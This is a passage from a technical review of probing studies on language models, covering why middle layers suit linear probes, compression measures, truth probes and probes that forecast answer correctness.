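On this account, a probe does best in the middle layers because the model has built its features by then but has not yet converted them into a prediction. This explanation is partly circular, because Lad and colleagues use rising probe accuracy as one of the signs of the second stage. Their damage experiments are independent evidence, but they measure the model's output. If a model still performs well without layer 14, other layers may be doing similar computations, and the experiment doesn't show what information a probe could find in layer 14.

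Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and the measurements average over many tokens that the model may process quite differently. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

### Compression within a prompt

To test whether middle layers compress the input, one needs a measure of compression. Skean and colleagues used matrix-based entropy. Take a prompt with L tokens and stack their activations at one layer as the rows of a matrix Z. The Gram matrix

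K = Z Zᵀ

then contains the product of every pair of token vectors. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … describe how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum turns them into shares pᵢ, and the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The exponential of the entropy, exp(S), can be read as an effective number of directions. If four directions have equal shares of 0.25, S is log 4, or 1.39, and exp(S) is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, S is 0.17 and exp(S) is about 1.2, because nearly everything lies along one of the four directions.

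Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, is a similar measure, but it uses the shares of the singular values of Z, which are the square roots of these eigenvalues. It is never smaller than exp(S), because squaring the singular values shifts the shares towards the largest one. Skean and colleagues state the reverse inequality as a theorem, but a small example contradicts it. Singular values of 2 and 1 have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an effective rank of 1.89. The eigenvalues are then 4 and 1, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so exp(S) is 1.65. A high effective rank therefore doesn't guarantee a high entropy, as it would if the theorem were correct.

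Skean and colleagues' measurements don't depend on this theorem. On Wikipedia text, the entropy of Pythia-410M dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the last layers. In BERT it stayed high throughout, and in Mamba the curve was much flatter than in Pythia. Pythia's dip deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon stabilized. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger ones had deeper dips. When Skean and colleagues filled prompts with repeated tokens, entropy in the middle layers fell further, as expected of a measure of redundancy.

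Of the five image models, only the autoregressive AIM had a dip like Pythia's, so Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training. They suggest that a model that processes text from left to right has to filter out details in its middle layers, whereas BERT processes the whole text at once and can keep more.

Mamba also learns to predict the next token but doesn't show a deep dip, so autoregressive training alone is evidently not enough to produce one. A dip also isn't necessary for good middle layers, since intermediate layers outperform the last one in both BERT and Mamba. The image models differ in many ways besides their training objective, so AIM's dip could have another cause. A cleaner test would train the same transformer twice on the same data, once to predict the next token and once to fill in masked tokens.

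The correlations with task performance are also weaker evidence than they appear. For Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues report strong associations between a layer's average task score and all their measures of its activations, including entropy. But the model has only 24 layers, and neighbouring layers are similar, so any two quantities that bend smoothly around mid-depth will be strongly associated, whether or not one affects the other.

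Their 2024 paper compares two models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In Llama 3, the entropy of intermediate layers had a correlation of −0.43 with performance, so lower entropy went with better results. They found no correlation in Mamba2, but that model scored 26.8 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25, so there was hardly any above-chance performance for entropy to correlate with.

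### A single very long vector

What looks like compression of the whole prompt may be mostly the work of one token. In many transformers, the first token's activation grows enormously after the first few layers. Researchers call this a massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that it forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c = M/R. The largest share then satisfies

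p₁ ≥ c / (c + 1)

and any alignment between the other tokens and the first makes it larger still. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular and equally long. The entropy is log 100, or 4.61, and there are 100 effective directions. Now make the first vector 100 times longer and leave the rest alone. The first direction's share becomes 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.10, and the effective number of directions is 1.1, even though the other 99 tokens are as varied as before.

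In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured, the entropy fell at the same layers where the first token's vector grew. Their interventions give much stronger evidence about the cause of this drop than the correlation across layers does. In Llama 3 8B, they removed only what the first layer's feedforward step adds to the first token. The massive activation never formed, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 on their scale instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several steps, and they had to block all of them to remove the drop in entropy.

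It also casts doubt on whether the dip shows a model discarding noise and keeping meaning. The first token's activation can't depend on later tokens, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that it becomes nearly the same for every input. A probe on the last token doesn't read this vector. Mamba has no attention, so its flat entropy curve would make sense if massive activations come from the way transformers use attention.

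Massive activations might still help the middle layers indirectly. They occur with attention sinks, in which attention heads put most of their weight on the first token and so add almost nothing to the token being processed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that this stops tokens from mixing too much between roughly 20 and 85 per cent depth, and that the mixing before this phase and the refinement after it explain why the best layer differs between tasks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes its findings on massive activations as complementing this theory. But the intervention experiment measured entropy, attention and vector lengths, so it does not show whether blocking the massive activation would make the middle layers harder to probe.

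### Variation between prompts

Prompt entropy describes how the tokens of one text differ from each other. A probe has to tell different texts apart, so variation between prompts matters more. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured the variation between prompts by taking one last-token activation per prompt and estimating the intrinsic dimension of the resulting points, which is the number of independent quantities needed to describe a point's position locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two numbers are enough to locate a point on it.

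The estimate comes from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. If r(k) is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour, then approximately

r(2k) / r(k) = 2^(1/d), so d = log 2 / log( r(2k) / r(k) )

On a two-dimensional sheet, one has to go 1.41 times as far to find twice as many neighbours. If 1.02 times as far is enough, the dimension is about 35.

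Cheng, Doimo and colleagues applied a refined version of this method to five models with 32 layers each, using 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens in most layers, although each activation has 4,096 entries. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the way through the model. In OPT, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. The dimension stayed low on shuffled text, and an untrained model had no peak. The peak therefore depends on the model having learned something about language and on structure in the input.

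Around the peak, probes got worse at recovering superficial facts, such as the length of a sentence, and reached their best accuracy on grammar and meaning. After the peak, the dimension fell, but accuracy on grammar and meaning mostly didn't. So probes can work without a high dimension, and the peak may only mark where the model finishes building these features. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better. The rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and prediction error was 0.65 across 15 combinations of model and text collection, but these included only five models.

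Entropy can fall in the same region where dimension rises because entropy compares the tokens within a prompt, while dimension compares the last tokens of different prompts. Suppose there are two prompts with two tokens each. At an early layer, both prompts have the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), in that order. Each prompt has two effective directions, but the last tokens are identical and so don't distinguish the prompts. At a middle layer, both tokens of the first prompt are (1, 0) and both tokens of the second are (0, 1). The variation within each prompt has disappeared, but the last tokens now differ. Something like this would happen if every token's vector came to encode the gist of its own prompt. A first token with a massive vector can also lower the entropy within a prompt without changing the last tokens.

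Skean and colleagues give a theorem that seems to suggest the opposite, but their proof omits the division by the sum of the eigenvalues that their own definition requires. The theorem says that when tokens within each prompt vary little, entropy across prompts, computed from one average vector per prompt, grows more slowly with the number of prompts. With the division included, N prompts whose average vectors are equally long and perpendicular have the maximum entropy, log N, regardless of how much the tokens within each prompt vary.

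The choice of vector could also explain a disagreement between studies. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues report that Valeriani and colleagues found meaning emerging where the intrinsic dimension was low. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens instead of taking the last one, and tested for meaning by comparing nearest neighbours instead of training a probe.

### Evidence from brain recordings

Brain activity provides a check that doesn't rely on labels chosen by language researchers. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello used fMRI scans of three people and electrode recordings of nine, all listening to podcasts. They fitted a linear map from a model's activations to the recorded responses and tested it on new data, which amounts to training thousands of linear probes at once. In the six language models, the layer that best predicted the responses was at 40 to 70 per cent depth. A layer's intrinsic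 dimension tracked its success at predicting the fMRI responses, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across layers and models. Next-token prediction error correlated less strongly, at −0.63. An earlier paper, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024), found a similar link. It also found that the first phase, in which the model builds its features, takes up fewer layers as training continues.

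Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also tested whether high intrinsic dimension alone is enough to predict fMRI responses. They built random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' best layers, but the correlation between predicted and actual responses levelled off at about 0.04, while the models' layers exceeded 0.1. Conversely, training one layer of a speech model to predict brain responses raised both its intrinsic dimension and how much meaning probes could read from it. They conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features.

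López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found that middle layers usually match brain activity best. But the fit of the encoder of Whisper, a speech model, improves up to its last layer, and the fit peaks earlier in Llama models than in OPT models. The middle-layer peak agrees with the results from text probes, but it doesn't favour the compression theory over the stages theory, since both predict that the middle layers hold a general description of the text.

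### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The evidence that compression makes middle layers easier to read is only correlational. One could test the claim by blocking the massive activation, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did, and then fitting new probes at every layer. If compression is responsible, the middle layers should lose some of their advantage over the last layer. The altered model would also have to predict text about as well as before, because general damage could also lower the probes' accuracy.

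Some causal evidence for specialisation comes from images. When Odonnat and colleagues trained a vision model further on the target images, the most accurate layers moved towards the end. A similar test in language models could keep the model and the label fixed and vary only whether the next token depends on that label. For example, each film review in a set could be given two endings, "Overall, the film was" and "The film was released in". The review's sentiment strongly affects the next word after the first ending but hardly affects it after the second. If the last layers drop information that doesn't help predict the next token, a sentiment probe at the last token should lose more accuracy in the late layers with the second ending. Compression in the middle layers gives no reason to expect this difference, because the two versions share almost all of their text.

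Researchers have tested the stages account by intervening on the model, but they have measured only how the interventions affect its predictions. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues suggest removing layers or limiting the number of dimensions in parts of the model. Combining these interventions with probes could show where features arise. If the model builds features during the peak in intrinsic dimension, removing several layers there should make them harder for probes to read at every later layer. Removing the same number of layers after the peak should mostly harm next-token prediction and leave the features readable.

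## Probing studies of what a model knows

Nothing in the wording of "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" shows that it is false, so a probe that classifies such statements correctly must draw on something the language model learned in training, unless the test set gives the labels away in some other way. Researchers have therefore used true and false statements to measure a model's knowledge separately from its answers, which also depend on how the question is phrased and which token is sampled.

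### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell trained an early truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment and described it in detail in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). Azaria and Mitchell's statements covered six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For every topic except general science, they filled templates from tables and made false statements by swapping in a random wrong value, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They trained the probe, a small neural network, on last-token activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth.

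They tested five of the 32 layers in each of two models. In Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 83 per cent at layer 16 and fell steadily to 71 per cent at the last layer. Layer 16 was the earliest they tested, so accuracy may peak before it. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy was highest at layer 20, at 71 per cent, compared with 64 per cent at the last layer. A language model prompted with a few examples to label the statements itself was only about 54 per cent accurate. The same kind of probe on BERT's activations did no better, which suggests that the wording alone did not reveal the labels across topics. Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 probes per layer and got nearly the same numbers.

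The ranking of the layers reversed on a second test, which used 245 sentences that OPT had written and people had fact-checked. AUROC was 0.66 at layer 16 and 0.76 at both layer 28 and the last layer. The probes' scores were also too high overall, so the best threshold was close to 0.9, and with the usual threshold of 0.5, accuracy stayed below 64 per cent at every layer. The ranking may have reversed because a model assigns high probability to its own sentences, whereas a random wrong value is often improbable, so the two tests may depend on different features.

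Servedio and colleagues object to making false statements by filling templates with random values. A statement such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" is so unlikely that a probe could reject it as strange text. Some of the true statements are also so obscure that the model may never have learned them. Servedio and colleagues instead fill each template with every available value and use the model to compute how improbable each sentence is. They then favour the more probable false statements, and drop a fact if its true version isn't among the more probable sentences. They report that the earlier findings hold only in part, and that text written by the model remains difficult.

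*LUMOS* (2026) still uses Azaria and Mitchell's method. It uses separate data to choose which layer to probe, and adapts the probe to multiple-choice tests by attaching each of the four options to the question, scoring each combination and picking the option with the highest score.

### Finding truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels inherits the labellers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the final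 word. Then it fits a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. Without the second, the probe could get zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

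The unsupervised probe developed by Burns and colleagues reached 71.2 per cent accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the unsupervised probe missed much of the available information. Its training loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction it finds means "true", and Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher test accuracy. Many of the questions were about the sentiment or topic of a given text, so the results aren't only about stored facts.

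Another experiment put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models weren't misled, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. So at least in this model, the probe was not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

However, properties other than truth can satisfy the loss. A probe that gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer most people would choose and 0 to the other has zero loss, even where most people are wrong. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related objection that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" need not be knowledge.

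In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements to test whether truth corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. Probes trained on one kind of statement often worked on others. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely continuations of ordinary text did poorly at separating true from false statements, particularly where truth and likelihood diverged. This is evidence that truth probes detect more than whether text is plausible.

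Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), probed for quantities instead of yes-or-no labels. They gave Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures and works of art, and fitted linear regressions to predict coordinates and dates from the activations. Predictions were better for larger models and stopped improving at about the middle layers. The probes recovered a rough map of the world, which sentence plausibility cannot easily explain because the inputs were names and contained no claims. But the map shows only that the activations distinguish places by location, and a model could do that without being able to state the coordinates.

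### Answers that rank first but never appear

None of these studies defined what it would mean for a model to know more than its answers show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition based on ranking. Take a question, a set of plausible answers, and any method of scoring them. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to that method, is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

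K is much like an AUROC computed within a single question, except that ties count as failures. K = 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. An external score may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

Ranking answers to the same question is a stricter test of a probe than classifying isolated statements. A probe that only detects uncertainty could correctly label many statements as false, because models are often unsure when they are wrong, but it would have little basis for choosing between two answers to one question.

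Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answered every question 1,000 times with random sampling, and once more by taking the most likely token at each step. For 64 per cent of questions, the reference answer never came up, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human checks more than 99 per cent of the time.

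One study compared a linear probe with three external scores. Two of the scores measured how likely the model was to write the answer, one with a correction for length and one without. The third was the probability that the model would call a proposed answer correct when shown it with the question. The probe used the model's activations for the question and answer together, at the layer where it did best on a separate set of questions.

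The probe's training examples mattered too. A probe trained on invented wrong answers may learn which answers the model assigns high probability. If it is trained on the model's own answers, it may instead learn whether the model knows the subject at all, since wrong answers come mostly from questions the model can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained mainly on questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one the same model produced when sampled more randomly.

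For all three models and all four relations, the probe gave a higher average K than any external score. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how the methods can differ. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
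|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. The probe's ranking is perfect (K = 1) even though both correct answers score below 0.5. On average, 7.2 per cent of questions were extreme cases like this, in which the model never produced a correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent, but the probe's ranking was still perfect.

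This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the most likely token at each step gave the correct answer 21.2 per cent of the time, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7 per cent. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0 per cent, but this requires already knowing the answer.

The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores had no such training. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the experiment tested only three. Asking the model to check an answer worked better than measuring how likely the model was to write that answer, so a better way of asking might close more of the gap. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* found that correct answers often appear among a model's high-probability outputs even when the model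 gives another answer. Output probabilities can therefore reveal some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers without a probe. They don't explain the extreme cases, in which the model gave the reference answer almost no chance.

### Labels that the wording gives away

A probe can score well without detecting knowledge if certain words tend to appear with certain labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, checked for this on public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar material. They used a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words and short phrases in a text but ignores how they fit together. On the 14 datasets where they could run the check, it reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of these datasets, an activation probe trained on only 32 examples scored at least 0.90. Such a score is weak evidence that the activations provide information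 beyond the text itself.

Their solution is to build datasets from minimal pairs, two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. For the truth dataset, they took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote one template for each of 37 relations. One pair reads:

- Bruce Darnell served in United States Army. (true)
- Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps. (false)

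Each false statement uses an answer that is true of someone else. "United States Marine Corps" also occurs in true statements, so a classifier gains little from learning only which words go with "false". The probe is also tested on relations absent from its training data, so it can't rely on what it learned about military branches.

Wu and Wei built five more datasets in this way. In one, an assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim. In another, the same content appears with a policy it violates or with one it doesn't. The other three contain harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. The requests appear on their own in one dataset, inside jailbreak prompts in another, and hidden in data that an AI agent reads in the third. Each of the five datasets has at least about a million training examples and 36,000 test examples.

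Even in minimal pairs, the wording can reveal which statement is true or which request is harmful. In one test relation, the answer is a person's given name, and the true answer often resembles the full name, as with "Gen'ichi" for Genichi Kawakami. A classifier given only the text of a single statement reached an AUROC of 0.85 on this relation. Wu and Wei left the relation in the test set, so part of the measured performance on truth may come from spelling. Claude wrote both the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. The word "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one. Editing reduced this excess to 7,377, a small share of the 522,671 pairs, but a probe can combine many such cues.

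### How the error falls with model size and labels

Wu and Wei probed 20 base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 families. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no chat training. They trained each probe on ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, and measured its error as E = 1 − AUROC. Their main results use a probe that reads all layers, which does better than a one-layer probe when labels are plentiful.

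On the truth dataset with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion. The seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a power law,

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model size multiplies the error by 0.86, so halving the error takes a model roughly 25 times as large. In the other families, each doubling multiplies it by between 0.76 (Qwen3.5) and 0.93 (Ministral 3). The error also fell with size on every other dataset, most slowly for policy violations.

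The second law describes what happens with fewer labels. With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As D grows, the fraction shrinks to zero and the error approaches E(N). The error is halfway between 0.5 and E(N) when D = B/√N, so larger models need fewer labels to reach that point. For Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400.

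This law is only approximate. For Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 labels, it gives an error of about 0.14, but in the experiment it took about 16,000 labels to reach 0.15. Across the Qwen2.5 measurements on truth, the error typically differed from the law by 0.03, and by at most 0.115. The laws are still useful for forecasting: when fitted to the smaller models of a family, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases.

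The lower error in larger models could mean that they know more of the facts, or that the same knowledge is easier to read from their activations. The truth dataset can't distinguish between these explanations because it deliberately includes obscure people and places. Results from partly trained models fit the first explanation but don't exclude the second. In OLMo 3 7B, the error of a one-layer probe was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps and 0.111 in the finished base model.

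The dataset about agreeing with users includes only facts that a small Qwen2.5 chat model judged correctly in both versions. On this dataset, the 72-billion-parameter model's error fell to 0.05 with 2,200 labels, a level it never reached on the full truth dataset. Part of the remaining error on the full dataset may therefore come from obscure facts the model doesn't know. But only about one in eight pairs passed the filter, and random answers would pass one in four, so the small model may have judged some of the included facts correctly by chance.

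### The best layer for truth

Wu and Wei also tested every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labels and a linear probe on the last token. The last column shows how much lower the error was at the best layer than at the last layer.

| Parameters | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 18 | 64% | 0.085 |
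| 3 billion | 36 | 27 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 31 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 45 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.018 |

The best layer was always between 64 and 80 per cent depth, late in the middle layers. Its advantage over the last layer is unlikely to be due to chance, given 36,000 test statements, at least in the smaller models. The first layer did little better than guessing, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48.

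The last layer's disadvantage shrinks from about 0.08 to about 0.02 as the models grow, but the error shrinks too. According to the power law that Wu and Wei fitted to this probe, the largest model's error is about a quarter of the smallest model's, so the disadvantage changes much less relative to the error. Whether it matters depends on the use, since a reduction of 0.02 is small when the error is 0.18 but substantial when it is 0.06.

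### Belief, plausibility and common opinion

A truth probe could be detecting what the model in some sense believes, what sounds plausible, or what people usually say. These coincide for most test statements. For example, "Denver is in the United States" is true, sounds plausible, and matches nearly every text about where Denver is.

Minimal pairs remove many cues in the wording, but the true answer can still be more plausible than the false one. In one of Wu and Wei's pairs, the original language of the film *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* is either Hindi or Korean, and someone who had never heard of the film could guess the answer from the title. Several of Wu and Wei's relations concern languages, countries or sports, which Gekhman and colleagues mostly avoided because the answers are easy to guess. Part of the improvement with model size may therefore come from better guessing. Repeating the analysis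 with false answers that fit the subject equally well, such as another Indian language, could test this.

The evidence from *Inside-Out* is stronger on this point because the wrong answers came from the model itself. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "BMW" near the bottom, although the model assigned that answer a probability of 76 per cent. A probe that detected only an answer's likelihood couldn't produce that ranking. Given this result and Marks and Tegmark's results on likely text, plausibility doesn't convincingly explain everything truth probes find, though it can still inflate their scores on easier datasets.

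Common opinion is harder to rule out. The labels in both studies come from Wikidata, which records what published sources state, so a probe that detects "what a reliable text would say" would score the same as one that detects the model's belief. To distinguish the two, one could train a probe on ordinary facts and test it on popular misconceptions that the model corrects when asked directly. If the probe scored the popular but false version higher, it would be detecting common opinion.

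*LLMs Know More than They Show* found that probes trained to detect a model's errors on one dataset failed on others, and concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways. A probe's success on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that the model has a "belief" in the sense of a single verdict it applies across subjects. Calling what the probe detects a "belief" also suggests that the model uses it when it answers, which the probe's success doesn't show.

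## Studies that forecast a response before it is written

A forecasting probe predicts a property of an answer before the model starts writing it, unlike a truth probe, which classifies an existing statement. To train a forecasting probe, a researcher stores the activation at the last token of each prompt, lets the model answer, and has a program or another model label the answers, for instance as correct or incorrect. The forecast for a new prompt comes early enough to send the prompt to a stronger model or, as in the tool-call studies described earlier, to look something up before answering.

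A different way of choosing tokens, a tighter length limit or a stricter grader can change the labels without changing the activation at the end of the prompt.

### Whether the answer will be correct

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on about 60,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The models always took the most likely token, so each question had one fixed answer. The probe was the difference between the model's mean activation on questions it got right and its mean activation on questions it got wrong. The researchers used 10,000 questions to choose the layer and the rest to train and test the probe. They then applied the same probe, without retraining, to five other question sets, which covered the countries of cities, birth years of notable people, Olympic medals, simple arithmetic, and grade-school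 maths word problems from GSM8K.

They compared the probe with two text baselines, a logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees. Both were trained on the same labels as the probe, but their only input was an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each language model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the six models.

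| Questions | Probe | Text, logistic regression | Text, decision trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The decision trees beat the probe on trivia for all six models, but the probe did better on most other questions, often by a wide margin. A text baseline can learn which topics a model handles well, but that only helps if the same topics come up again. The activation seems to reflect something more general, such as whether the model has information about the subject. When a model replied that it didn't know, the question usually scored at the bottom of the probe's range, lower than questions it answered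 wrongly. Some wrong answers with high scores were near misses, such as 1892 for the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

The comparison on trivia somewhat favours the decision trees, because they can learn much more complicated patterns than the difference-of-means probe used on the activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't train decision trees on the activations, so their results don't show which input is more informative when the method is the same. The simpler probe has the advantage of needing little data. It worked well with 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the full training set.

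Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probe failed on GSM8K because factual recall and mathematical reasoning have separate internal signals. But their models solved only 11 to 44 per cent of the GSM8K problems, whereas the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 69 per cent in experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues. The prompts probably discouraged the larger models from writing out their working. If so, the labels partly reflect the answer format. Forecasts can carry over from one kind of maths to another. Probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on MATH, a collection of competition problems, reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K in six of seven model settings.

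### Hallucination and the best layer

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, set out to detect hallucinations, but they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, so the task is the same as predicting correctness. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Their method inserts a few tokens that don't correspond to any words into the input, usually about five at the beginning. Training adjusts the tokens' embeddings together with the probe's weights, so that the model's layers produce an activation that is easier for the probe to use.

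The artificial-token method outperformed an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset when both used the finished answer. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, for example, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868. The method also outperformed the probe in eight of nine combinations when it made its forecast before the answer was written and the probe still used the finished answer.

The added tokens change the model's computation, so a high score shows what the frozen model can compute about its chances of success when the tokens are present. Some of that information may be absent from its normal activations. The method also takes more compute. Training took 85 minutes on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for the largest model on GSM8K. The tokens come before the prompt and change every later activation, so the model has to process the prompt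 a second time to produce its normal answer.

The best layers in the two studies vary considerably. For the Qwen3 models, the table gives the median over the three datasets when the probe uses only the prompt.

| Model | Layers | Best relative depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 47% | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 53% | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
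| Ministral 8B | 36 | 53% | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 | 70% | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 82% | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 96% | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 68% | Mrykhin and Malykh |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 69% | Mrykhin and Malykh |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 83% | Mrykhin and Malykh |

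Mrykhin and Malykh found a median best depth of 58 per cent for TriviaQA, 69 per cent for GSM8K and 83 per cent for MedQA. They suggest counting layers from the end instead, since the medians for the three models lie 9 to 11 layers before the last. Three models from one family are weak evidence for this rule, and the distance ranges from 9 to 15 layers across datasets.

Much of this variation may not matter, since accuracy again levels off near the middle of the model. But the best layer for the training questions can be a poor choice for new ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction from the layer at 96 per cent depth predicted success at arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.84, while the one from 41 per cent depth reached 0.98. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the earlier layer using the arithmetic results, but a gap of 0.14 is too large to be due to chance.

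### Length, characters and other features of the answer

Correctness is only one property of an answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small nonlinear probes to forecast six:

- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal the model introduces into a story
- which option it picks after explaining its reasoning
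- whether that option is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement is right

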